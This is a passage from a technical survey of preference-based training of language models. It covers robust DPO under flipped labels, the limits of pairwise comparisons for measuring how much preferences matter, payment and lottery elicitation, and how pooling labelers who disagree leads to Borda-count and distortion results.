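Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, remove this distortion by changing the DPO loss, assuming that the developer knows q. Write L(reported) for the DPO loss with the label as recorded and L(reversed) for the loss with the label swapped. The aim is to find weights A and B for which

A · L(reported) + B · L(reversed)

equals, on average over the flips, the loss with the label that the judge intended. With probability 1 − q, the reported label is the intended one, so the intended label's loss gets weight A. With probability q, it gets weight B. For the wrong label's loss, the weights are the other way round. The average is correct if

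(1 − q)A + qB = 1 and qA + (1 − q)B = 0

Solving these equations gives the loss for their method, robust DPO or rDPO:

[(1 − q) · L(reported) − q · L(reversed)] / (1 − 2q)

With q = 0.1, the weights are 1.125 and −0.125. The same correction works for fitting a reward model.

The minus sign is essential, but not every later paper prints it. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) gives the formula above. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, use the name rDPO for a formula with a plus sign and no division:

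(1 − q) · L(reported) + q · L(reversed)

Chowdhury and colleagues call this the conservative loss and treat it as a different method. It discourages overconfidence by allowing for some wrong labels, which has the same effect as flipping labels a second time. When 10% of labels are flipped, plain DPO estimates true differences of 2 and 5 as about 1.4 and 2.1, and the conservative loss reduces these to about 1.1 and 1.5. With unlimited data, the version with the minus sign recovers 2 and 5.

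Another option is to include the flips in the link function by fitting the scores to the recorded win rate, q + (1 − 2q)p, where q is the probability that a label is flipped and p is the win rate without flips. The average loss then differs from the loss on clean labels, which is why Chowdhury and colleagues reject this method, but it is still lowest at the true score differences. With a known q and unlimited data, the method therefore also recovers those differences.

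Chowdhury and colleagues show that if each label is flipped with probability q, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many labels as DPO needs without flips. That is 1.6 times as many when q is 10% and 25 times as many when it is 40%. Their proof applies to policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, apart from a normalising term, and requires the reference policy's responses to cover those features well.

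In one experiment, GPT-2 Large was trained to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, a sentiment classifier gave the reviews an average score of 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for the conservative loss. DPO trained on clean labels also scored 0.99. This shows that rDPO's correction can make up for heavy label noise, but the experiment didn't test whether it recovers the sizes of preferences.

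When each pair has only one label, a model flexible enough to fit each pair separately can keep lowering the corrected loss by exaggerating every difference. This happens because the loss subtracts L(reversed), which grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in the labeled order. The theorem avoids this by limiting the size of the parameters.

### When the flip rate is unknown

Developers rarely know q, and a wrong value can do more harm than no correction. If there are no flips but the developer corrects for 10%, a true difference of 2 becomes 3.7, and any response that wins more than 90% of the time gets an infinite advantage. Chowdhury and colleagues choose q by cross-validation. A developer could also estimate q from pairs in which one response is obviously better, since nearly all the labels favoring the worse response must be flips.

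This assumes every pair has the same flip rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the rate vary from pair to pair, which seems more realistic, since labelers probably misread long technical answers more often than short ones. The developer then needs a correct model of how the rate varies.

Finding the individual flips is even harder. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a developer who knows the true difference in a pair and sees one label, which has a 50% chance of being flipped. If the difference is 2, the best guess about whether the label is flipped is wrong 12% of the time, because a Bradley–Terry judge sometimes prefers the worse response even without a flip. Identifying every flip among n pairs requires differences of about ln n or more, which is 11.5 for 100,000 pairs.

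Luo and colleagues propose a method that gives less weight to labels that disagree with the fitted model, and reverses those that disagree strongly. This may produce a better policy, but it is risky for a developer who wants to measure the size of a preference. The labels that look most suspicious are upsets, where the option the model rates lower wins, and genuine upsets are the evidence that the preference is not even larger. The theorem for their method accordingly guarantees the direction of the fitted preference parameters but not their length.

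### Does the win rate measure what matters?

Even with no flipped labels and a known link function, a high win rate may show only that two answers are easy to tell apart. Nearly every labeler will prefer an answer that spells the user's name correctly to one that misspells it. Few labelers will notice when an answer recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, although that error matters far more.

Thurstone's model makes the objection precise. If the noise in the judge's perception of each option has standard deviation s, the win rate depends on

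(u(a) − u(b)) / (√2 · s)

The win rate therefore measures the difference relative to the noise. This is harmless if the noise level s is the same for every pair. But suppose the options in one pair differ by 1 with s = 0.5, and those in another differ by 4 with s = 4. The better option wins 92% of the time in the first pair and 76% in the second, so the smaller difference looks larger.

How a developer presents the options can have a similar effect. In one model that Zhang and Ying simulated, the judge finds it easier to tell two runs apart when the better one comes first. For a difference of 2, the better run wins 94% of the time if it comes first and 84% if it comes second. A developer who assumed the Bradley–Terry model would estimate the difference as 2.7 from the first order and 1.7 from the second.

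Checking that the estimates add up doesn't answer the objection. A judge's choices could fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly even if the scores reflect how noticeable the differences are rather than how much they matter.

The problem may not affect the search for the best option. If the noise varies smoothly from point to point, the factor γ in the comparison gradient varies too, but G(x) still points in the direction of ∇f(x), so only the length of the search's steps is wrong. This argument works only for a single objective, where the developer never has to weigh a gain on one question against a loss on another.

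Chen and colleagues respond by defining the goal by the judge's answers instead of f, as in their guarantee that the judge would not clearly prefer any short step. Wang and colleagues do the same for policies with the von Neumann winner, a policy, possibly randomised, that wins at least half of its comparisons on average against any other policy. Such a policy always exists, even if the judge prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. A developer can check these goals against the judge's answers, but they leave out importance. For example, if the only alternative is a policy that always gives decent answers, a policy that is slightly better 60% of the time and disastrous 40% of the time is the von Neumann winner.

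The most direct reply is to collect different data. The developer could ask people how much they would pay for the better answer, or have them choose between gambles. A person who prefers B for certain to a 65% chance of A and a 35% chance of C reveals something about how much the differences matter, even if A, B and C are all easy to tell apart.

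## Objectives that average over many prompts

A language model uses one set of parameters for every prompt, so a change that improves its answers to some prompts can worsen its answers to others. Suppose a developer can adjust only the brevity of the model's answers. Brevity is harmful in medical advice but welcome in small talk, and the two kinds of prompt are equally common. The table shows how much each extra unit of brevity adds to the loss under two possible objectives.

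| | Medical questions | Small talk | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First objective | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Second objective | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The model should write longer answers under the first objective and shorter ones under the second. But an exact judge makes the same choices under both, preferring the longer medical answer and the shorter chat reply. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the comparison gradient, use these slopes to prove that any estimate of the better direction is wrong at least half the time for one of the two objectives, however many exact comparisons it uses. They credit Saha and colleagues with the earlier observation that such comparisons may not identify the best option. Exact comparisons were enough to find both the gradient's direction and the optimum with a single objective, but they may not be enough to find either when the objective averages over just two prompts.

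### When random errors repair the damage

A gap-dependent judge can tell these objectives apart. Suppose the developer cuts brevity by 0.1 and asks a Bradley–Terry judge to compare the old and new answers to randomly chosen prompts. Under the first objective, the judge prefers the new answer 57.4% of the time on medical questions and 47.5% of the time in small talk, for an average of 52.5%. Under the second objective, the rates are 52.5% and 42.6%, for an average of 47.5%. About 1,600 comparisons are enough to distinguish either average from 50% with reasonable confidence. Chen and colleagues show that the comparison gradient, averaged over prompts, is still a fixed multiple of the gradient of the average cost. Each comparison can use a new prompt.

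But averaging win rates works only for small changes. Suppose small talk is twice as common as medical questions. Under the first objective, longer answers are still better, since the gain of 3 on one medical question outweighs the loss of 1 on each of two small-talk prompts. If the developer cuts brevity by 0.1, the new answers win 50.8% of the time. With a cut of 2, the new medical answers win almost every time, but the new small-talk answers win only 12% of the time, and the overall win rate falls to 41%. When answers differ visibly, the overall win rate mostly reflects how many prompts a change helps. In that case, the developer has to use the link function to estimate the difference in utility on each prompt before averaging.

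Both approaches assume that the judge's noise has the same scale on every prompt. Win rates can't separate this noise from the size of a difference. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), doubling the noise cuts a judge's accuracy on a pair from 90% to 75%. Chen and colleagues' theorem allows the shape of the link function to vary between prompts but requires its slope at zero to be the same.

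Suppose the judge is four times as sensitive to differences in small talk as in medical advice. The true slopes of 3 for medical advice and −1 for small talk then look like 3 and −4. Their average appears to be −0.5 instead of 1, so the developer makes the answers shorter when they should be longer.

This could easily happen, since anyone can judge a chat reply but many people lack the knowledge to judge a medical answer. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) measured how much the probability of preference varies among responses to the same prompt, and found that prompts covered almost the whole possible range, from 0 to 0.25. But high variance can mean that the stakes are high or that the judge is sensitive, and comparisons within a prompt reveal only the product of stakes and sensitivity.

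A result by Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, shows exactly what the developer has to learn. Two utility functions rank all policies by average utility in the same way if and only if

u₁(x, y) = a · u₂(x, y) + b(x)

for some positive number a and some function b of the prompt x. The constant b(x) can differ between prompts because it adds the same amount to every policy's average. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, Bradley–Terry comparisons within a prompt can't determine that constant, so this gap in the data is harmless. But the factor a must be the same for all prompts. Exact comparisons don't determine a common factor, and neither do noisy ones if the noise scale varies in an unknown way.

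### A strategy that never comes first

Zhao and colleagues study how this ambiguity can harm a trained model. In their simplified picture of a language model, a router sorts each prompt into one of a limited number of internal categories and then picks one of the model's strategies for answering, possibly at random. Post-training changes the router but not the strategies. Zhao and colleagues base this picture on evidence that post-training mostly reinforces abilities the model already has, such as other researchers' finding that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well.

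Their simplest case has three strategies, three prompts and a router that can't tell the prompts apart. Here is a version with specific utilities:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Strategy B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

Strategy C has the highest total, although it is not the best on any single prompt. If C were worth 0.1 on the third prompt instead of 0.8, every comparison would stay the same, but C's total would fall to 1.9 and A would have the highest total, so no method that uses only comparisons can choose correctly in both cases.

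Zhao and colleagues say that standard RLHF would select A. They rely on an earlier result that RLHF acts like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival it beats on each ballot. A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2. That result applies when the reward model can't distinguish the prompts either. A reward model that takes the prompt as input could give C a different score on each one, but exact comparisons still wouldn't determine how large those scores should be.

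### Where the square root comes from

The general theorem mentioned earlier shows that the worst-case shortfall is a factor of at least roughly the square root of the number of strategies. An example with 100 strategies shows how the proof works.

1. Divide the prompts at random into ten groups. Each group ranks a different strategy first, which we can call its favourite. If there are enough prompts, every category that the router might use contains a nearly equal mix of the groups.
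2. Train the model on the rankings. In each category, it must use at least one of the ten favourites no more than a tenth of the time.
3. Now choose the utilities. For prompts in that category whose group has the neglected favourite, the favourite is worth 1 and everything else is worth almost nothing. For all other prompts, every strategy is worth about 0.01. Tiny differences keep the rankings as they were.

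The trained model's average is at most about 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019. A router that always used the neglected favourite would average 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, which is 5.7 times as much. The ratio grows with the square root of the number of strategies.

In this construction, the utilities of the strategies add up to 1 on every prompt. So a developer who knew that all prompts have the same total utility would still need to know whether the top strategy on a prompt is far better than the rest or only slightly better.

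### A link function that hides the stakes

Zhao and colleagues prove a second theorem, in which the judge makes random errors and the shortfall can be even larger, in proportion to the number of strategies. This may seem to contradict Chen and colleagues' result that gap-dependent errors repair the damage. The two results are consistent because Zhao and colleagues assume a different link. Their judge prefers a to b with probability

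u(a) / (u(a) + u(b))

The win rate here depends on the ratio of the two utilities. If two responses are worth 0.9 and 0.1, the better one wins 90% of the time. If they are worth 0.09 and 0.01, it still wins 90% of the time, although the difference in utility is only a tenth as large. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the win rate depends on the difference instead, so it would be 69% in the first case and 52% in the second.

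The ratio link is the logistic link applied to ln u, so a developer who fits the usual model to these answers learns ln u, apart from an unknown constant for each prompt. Adding a constant to ln u multiplies u by a factor, so the developer doesn't know the scale of u on each prompt. This is another case of unequal noise scales, because the judge's sensitivity to a small difference between two options worth about u is 1/(4u).

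Zhao and colleagues also object that nobody can verify the noise model, and they doubt that noise indicates how strong a preference is in reasoning tasks. Their second theorem shows that even a judge whose errors follow a known, regular pattern may not provide the information the developer needs.

### Evidence from reasoning models

Backtracking, in which a model stops to check or revise its reasoning, may be a real example of strategy C. Suppose that backtracking always lowers an answer's utility by 0.05, because it makes the answer longer, but on a fifth of prompts it also fixes a mistake, which adds 1. Backtracking then loses four out of five comparisons but raises average utility by 0.15. A model that could detect its own mistakes could backtrack only when it had made one, but detecting them is difficult. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to classify the backtracking in DeepSeek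 R1's answers to ten problems and found that the great majority served no purpose.

They then tested whether a judge would penalise backtracking. They took 50 questions from each of two benchmarks, MATH and LiveBench, and sampled ten responses per question from Gemini 2.0 Flash. They chose one correct response with backtracking and one without, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro which was better. The judge received either the instructions given to InstructGPT's labelers or a minimal request to pick the better response. The table shows how often it preferred the one without backtracking.

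| Pair | Instructions | LiveBench | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest direct, longest backtracking | InstructGPT | 52% | 78% |
| Shortest direct, longest backtracking | Minimal | 70% | 94% |
| Shortest of each kind | InstructGPT | 56% | 72% |
| Shortest of each kind | Minimal | 70% | 78% |

The judge preferred direct answers in every case, even when the shortest answer of each kind was used. But the experiment compares only pairs in which both answers are correct, so it leaves out prompts on which backtracking turns a wrong answer into a right one. A competent judge would prefer backtracking on those prompts. The judge was also a language model, and Zhao and colleagues did not train a model on its choices. The results show that backtracking loses to direct answers when it isn't needed, as the theory requires, but they don't show that preference training would remove backtracking.

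### The premises of the argument

The argument that comparisons can't guarantee a good average has four premises:

1. The judge compares only responses to the same prompt.
2. The answers contain no usable information about the strength of a preference.
3. The model can't choose the best response to every prompt separately.
4. The guarantee must hold for every utility that fits the answers.

A developer who can reject any one of these may be able to do better. How much better depends on which one it is, and some remedies require far more resources than others.

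### Asking for the strength of a preference

One remedy is to ask judges how much better the preferred response is. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) shows that this takes fewer questions than one might expect. The paper studies elections, but we can treat each prompt as a voter and each strategy as a candidate. For each prompt, the method starts from the full ranking and asks for the value of the top strategy. It then uses bisection on the ranking to find which strategies are worth at least about half as much, a quarter as much and so on. It rounds each strategy's value down to the nearest of these levels and chooses the strategy with the highest total across all prompts.

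With 100 strategies, this takes about 50 questions per prompt and guarantees that the best total is less than four times the winner's. In general, the number of questions per prompt grows as the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. If the judge's values are wrong by a constant factor, a weaker guarantee still holds. Amanatidis and colleagues choose one winner for all voters, but their proof also applies to a router, since a router can always use one strategy for every prompt.

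The judge can instead answer questions such as "Is A at least twice as good as B?", provided that the utilities on each prompt add up to 1. Without a normalisation like this, the answers, like the ratio link, don't show how much the choice of response matters on one prompt compared with another.

Whitfill and Slocum asked for money values, because a dollar is the same unit on every prompt. Five labelers looked at more than 25,000 pairs of responses and stated the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. (For some pairs, the labelers gave values relative to a reference improvement.) The labelers reported that this took 6–10% longer than only choosing. Whitfill and Slocum then changed the DPO loss so that the policy's implied difference in reward matches the payment w:

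(β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] − β log[π(z | x)/π₀(z | x)] − w)²

They prove that fitting a reward model to payments in a similar way, and then maximising average reward, always selects the best available model. The proof requires unlimited data, accurate payments and labelers for whom each extra dollar is worth the same.

On pairs held out from training, the new method's squared error in predicting payments was 56% lower than DPO's. This result shows that the payments contain a pattern a model can learn. It is weaker evidence that Bradley–Terry scores get the sizes wrong, because only the new method was trained to predict payments. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that payments don't follow the logistic distribution that Bradley–Terry implies. But Bradley–Terry describes how often a judge chooses each option in a given pair and doesn't restrict how utility differences vary from pair to pair.

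In a simulation where an existing reward model supplied the true utilities, training on exact differences raised the average reward by 50% more than training on exact choices did. The gains with real payments were smaller:

| Measure | DPO | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, substantive differences only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
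| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, training on payments does better where more is at stake and worse on style. But both methods ranked the responses barely better than chance, and Whitfill and Slocum give no error bars for these figures. The results also depend heavily on β. With β = 0.01, the first row becomes 50% and 65%, and with β = 0.25, both methods score 34%.

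The payments are hypothetical too. Whitfill and Slocum cite research finding that stated and actual payments usually don't differ greatly, but nobody has shown this for chatbot answers. Their labelers agreed only about 67% of the time on a separate set of pairs. Dividing each labeler's values by the standard deviation of those values removes differences in how freely people spend, but only if the labelers saw similar mixtures of prompts. A labeler who misses a dangerous error in a medical answer also won't offer to pay to have it fixed.

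Developers can collect cruder information more cheaply. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) notes that many datasets already label preferences as "strong" or "weak", and treats a strong preference as a utility difference above a fixed threshold. If the developer changes brevity by one unit in the opening example, a threshold of 2 separates the two objectives, because the strong preference is on medical questions under the first and in small talk under the second. But the threshold must represent the same utility difference on every prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a sign of preference strength. It recovered utility differences better than Bradley–Terry, though its advantage was smaller when the times were noisier. However, a quick choice may only mean that the difference between the responses was easy to see.

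Training also has to preserve the sizes of reward differences. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the rewards' standard deviation. If one prompt has two responses with rewards 3 and 0, and another has two with rewards 1 and 0, the results are +1 and −1 in both cases. This removes the difference in stakes between the prompts even if the reward model has learned it correctly. *GOPO* (2026) goes further, using only the ranks of the responses so that training doesn't rely on the size of rewards learned from comparisons. This is reasonable when the sizes are unreliable, but it can't favour a strategy whose few large gains outweigh many small losses.

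### Comparing across prompts

A judge could also compare a response to one prompt with a response to a different prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that reward models trained on such comparisons did better than those trained on same-prompt comparisons, across two datasets and six base models. The benefit was largest when the responses to each prompt were very similar. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) notes that the method assumes people can place responses to different prompts on a single scale of value.

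Even if such a scale exists, an exact ranking of all the responses may not be enough to determine which policy has the higher total. Suppose policy A's responses to two prompts are worth 10 and 5, and policy B's are worth 7 and 6. A has the higher total, 15 against 13. If B's responses were instead worth 9 and 8, the ranking of the four responses would be the same, but B would have the higher total, 17 against 15. The developer needs to know whether A's advantage on the first prompt is larger than B's on the second, and can't learn that from comparisons between single responses.

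A judge who compares whole policies does answer this question. In the opening example, the judge could compare a longer medical answer and a longer chat reply, taken together, with the two shorter ones. The judge then weighs the gain against the loss, and an exact answer shows which direction is better. But real models answer too many kinds of prompt for anyone to compare two of them this way easily. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a labeler might take weeks to choose between GPT-4o and Grok 3.

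Whitfill and Slocum used whole-model comparisons in a small test. In each of 401 cases, two models differed on only three prompts, and a labeler stated a preference between the models as well as a choice and a payment for each prompt. Training on payments selected a model the labeler liked at least as much as the other in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the rates were 92% and 33%, which add up to more than 100% because labelers sometimes liked both models equally. This is more direct evidence for payments than the benchmark scores are, but Whitfill and Slocum tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one after it gave promising results.

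### Using lotteries to measure utility

Comparisons can also reveal how much better one option is than another when the judge makes no random errors, if the judge compares lotteries. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a person whose choices between lotteries satisfy four consistency conditions acts as if maximising the average of some utility function. The choices determine that function except for its zero point and unit. The most important condition is independence, which requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which one the person prefers.

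Suppose a better medical answer is worth 3 more than a poor one, and a better chat reply is worth 1 more. The developer asks the judge to choose between two improvements to a model that answers both prompts badly:

- a better chat reply for certain
- a better medical answer with probability p, and otherwise no improvement

The certain improvement is worth 1 and the lottery is worth 3p, so the judge is indifferent when p = ⅓. The developer can find this point by bisection. The judge prefers the lottery at p = ½, the certain improvement at ¼, the lottery at ⅜ and the certain improvement at 5/16. These four answers place the ratio of the two gains between 2.7 and 3.2, and each further answer halves the remaining range of p. If the certain improvement, a better chat reply, were instead worth 3 and the lottery's prize were worth 1, the judge would prefer the chat reply even at p = 1.

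The lottery has to involve both prompts. Choices between lotteries over responses to a single prompt determine the relative sizes of differences on that prompt, but not how those differences compare with differences on another prompt. Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility proof covers this case, since its two preferences rank lotteries within each prompt identically and differ only in how much weight they give each prompt.

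A language model is a lottery, because users choose the prompts and the model samples the responses. Whitfill and Slocum use this to prove a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for models. In their version, the utility of a response includes how often its prompt occurs, so a common prompt with modest stakes can matter as much as a rare one with high stakes.

Comparing lotteries requires neither a link function nor a money value, but people find lotteries hard to judge. In laboratory experiments, people's choices often violate the independence axiom. A developer who used this method would need to check that different lotteries gave consistent values.

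### More capable models and typical objectives

Larger models can distinguish more kinds of prompt, so they come closer to choosing a strategy separately for each prompt. Rankings would be enough if they could do so fully. But a prompt doesn't always show which strategy it needs. For example, the need for backtracking may not be clear until the model has made a mistake. Whitfill and Slocum also tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that the loss on 27% of them was higher than at the start, even though the average loss fell. They interpret this as a trade-off between prompts, although overfitting could have the same effect.

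Even a model that distinguishes every prompt perfectly faces a trade-off between prompts if training limits its divergence from the reference policy. Suppose there are two equally common prompts, each with two responses that the reference policy writes equally often. The better response has a utility of 3 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, and the worse responses have a utility of 0. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the optimal policy writes the better response 95% of the time on the first prompt and 73% of the time on the second, for an average utility of 1.79. If the developer mistakenly swaps the utilities of the two better responses, the percentages swap too, and the average falls to 1.57 for the same total divergence. That is still well above the reference policy's average of 1, because the policy still favors the better response on both prompts.

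The remaining premise is that the guarantee must cover the worst case. Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023), in *Beyond the worst case*, replaced worst-case utilities with random ones, drawn independently for each voter and candidate from the same distribution. They found that every voting rule that uses only rankings still does badly on average. But if each candidate is worth either 0 or 1 to each voter, asking each voter how much they value just one candidate is enough for a nearly optimal result.

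Real prompts have more structure than either analysis accounts for. Zhao and colleagues' proof requires the number of prompts to be much larger than the logarithm of the number of ways the router could sort them. For a model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each, a simple count gives a logarithm of up to 78 billion, so a shortfall by a factor of ten might require about 8 trillion equally likely prompts. There are enough possible prompts if every rewording counts separately, as it does in their model. But the proof assigns prompts to groups at random, so two wordings of the same question may need different strategies. An objective that treats similar prompts alike would rule out many of these hard cases, but not the opening example, where the developer can easily tell medical questions from small talk but still doesn't know how much each matters.

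## Comparisons pooled from people who disagree

A company asks its customers, who are students applying to university, to compare a chatbot's answers. Some of the answers mention the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use this example to show how pooled comparisons can mislead a developer. Suppose the utilities are:

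| | Share of customers | Answer with the grant | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income students | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| High-income students | 80% | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The answer with the grant is worth 2.5 times as much on average. But if all customers pick the answer they prefer, 80% of the comparisons go against it, because most customers mildly prefer the answer without the grant and only a minority strongly prefer the one with it. The developer therefore trains the chatbot to leave the grant out.

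The same thing happened with medical questions and small talk in the previous section, where one judge answered different prompts. A developer at least knows which prompt each comparison belongs to, but a standard reward model doesn't take the labeler's identity as input, and many labelers may see a given prompt only once. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the choices but isn't available to the reward model.

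### The Borda count

The Borda count of a response is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn rival:

B(y) = average over rivals z of P(y beats z)

If all rivals are equally likely, this ranks responses in the same order as the Borda voting rule described earlier. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss also ranks responses in this order, if the data are unlimited and the model can give each response any score.

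At the lowest point of the loss, changing a single score slightly makes no difference. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives

average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = B(y)

The fitted scores reproduce each response's overall win rate, even when no scores could reproduce the win rate of every pair. If we count a response drawn against itself as half a win, the overall win rate predicted by the scores is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response y. A response with a higher Borda count, meaning a higher overall win rate, must therefore have a higher score.

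Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that also works when the developer draws both responses independently from any one distribution, such as the reference policy. The Borda count then compares each response with others drawn from that same distribution. With other ways of choosing pairs, the scores need not follow the Borda count.

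With only two responses, the Borda count picks the majority's choice. With three, it can go wrong even when every majority is right. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, people make no errors and have these utilities:

| | 60% of people | 30% | 10% | Average utility | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| Response b | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
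| Response c | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 25% |

Response a beats each of the others 60% of the time, and its average utility is more than twice as high as theirs. But b has the highest Borda count because it beats c 90% of the time.

Including a response that nobody ranks first can also change the winner. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) consider five people choosing a colour. Two prefer red to green and green to blue, and three prefer blue to red and red to green. Red wins 7 of its comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red has the highest Borda count although three of the five people like blue best. Without green, blue would win by 3 to 2. The three can also make blue win by pretending to prefer green to red, which lowers red's count to 4.

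Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this ranks each response by how many others it beats by a majority, which would put *a* first in the table above and blue first among the colours. Majority voting wouldn't help the low-income students, who are outvoted on the only pair that matters to them.

Pooling doesn't distort the ranking if disagreement behaves like random noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count ranks responses in the same order as average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and identically distributed across responses, and their distribution meets a mild condition. The grant example violates independence because the people who gain from one answer lose from the other.

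Giving labelers different instructions can have the same effect as pooling labelers who disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which labelers judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They fitted one reward model to the pooled data and one to each part, then tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The pooled model scored the harmful response above a safe one for 25% of these prompts, compared with 52% for the helpfulness model and 4% for the harmlessness model.

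They then fitted a distribution of scores to each response, so that a wide distribution would indicate disagreement. Judging responses by the low end of that distribution cut the rate to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%. This cautious rule is suited to avoiding harm, but it wouldn't favor the grant, which most customers rate below the alternative.

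### Cycles and the von Neumann winner

Sometimes no scores can fit the majority's choices. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with three people:

| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | red | green | blue |
| Second choice | blue | red | green |
| Third choice | green | blue | red |

Two of the three people prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. No single objective can agree with all three majorities, because it would have to rank red above blue, blue above green and green above red. Each person's preferences are consistent, so the cycle comes entirely from pooling. A reward model fitted to these choices gives all three colours the same score, and small random differences in training may then push the policy towards one of them.

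The von Neumann winner, the policy described earlier that wins at least half of its comparisons on average against any other, still exists here. Voting theorists call it a maximal lottery. With Ana, Bob and Carla, it picks each colour a third of the time. If red beats blue 55% of the time, blue beats green 60% and green beats red 65%, it picks blue with probability ½, red with probability ⅓ and green with probability ⅙. Against a policy that always picks red, for example, it wins

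½ · 0.45 + ⅓ · 0.50 + ⅙ · 0.65 = 0.50

and the same sum for blue or green also gives 0.50.

A two-player game shows why a von Neumann winner always exists. Each player submits a policy, and the player whose response a random person prefers wins. The rules treat both players alike, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem each has a policy, the von Neumann winner, that wins at least half the time whatever the other does. If one response beats every other by a majority, the von Neumann winner always gives that response, so it picks blue in the five-person example, with or without green.

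Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards this goal. The developer fits a model that predicts which of two responses a randomly chosen person would prefer, instead of one that scores each response separately. The policy then trains against earlier versions of itself. As in RLHF, a KL penalty keeps it close to a reference policy.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how badly such methods can serve a population on average. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person prefers a to b with probability

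σ(β · (u(a) − u(b)))

Here β measures how sensitive people are to differences in utility. It isn't the weight of the KL penalty, for which earlier sections used the same letter. With β = 5, a person picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99.3% of the time. The distortion of a method is the largest possible value, over all populations, of

best achievable average utility / average utility of the method's policy

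with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method may achieve only half of what is possible. If there is a KL constraint, "achievable" means achievable within it.

In the grant example, random errors help the minority:

| β | Answer with the grant wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6% |
| 5 | 50.1% |
| 10 | 41.5% |
| No errors | 20% |

When β = 1, the high-income students barely notice the difference between the answers and choose almost at random. The low-income students pick the answer with the grant 73% of the time, which is enough for it to win overall. As β rises, the high-income students choose more and more consistently, but the low-income students' rate soon reaches its limit of 100%. Less noise therefore makes the pooled result worse, although it usually made the search faster with a single judge.

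But when judges are noisy (small β), all the win rates are close to 50%, and the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows as 1/β² in Gölz and colleagues' bound.

### The unavoidable factor

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when the number of possible responses is large. This factor is about 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5. For large β it is close to β/2, and it has no limit as the errors disappear.

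The grant example shows how the proof works. With β = 5, reducing the share of low-income students from 20% to 19.9% makes the two answers tie. Suppose the chatbot can now mention any one of 100 topics. Low-income students care only about the grant, and high-income students give the grant a utility of 0 and each of the other topics a utility of 0.1. Each topic then has a 50% chance of winning any comparison, so even unlimited data can't show which topic is the grant. Whatever method the developer uses, the policy picks at least one topic no more than 1% of the time, and that topic could be the grant. If it is, the average utility is about 0.08, when it could have been 0.20. Using more topics, and a value smaller than 0.1 with the shares adjusted to keep the tie, brings the ratio of the best possible average utility to the policy's as close to 2.53 as we like.

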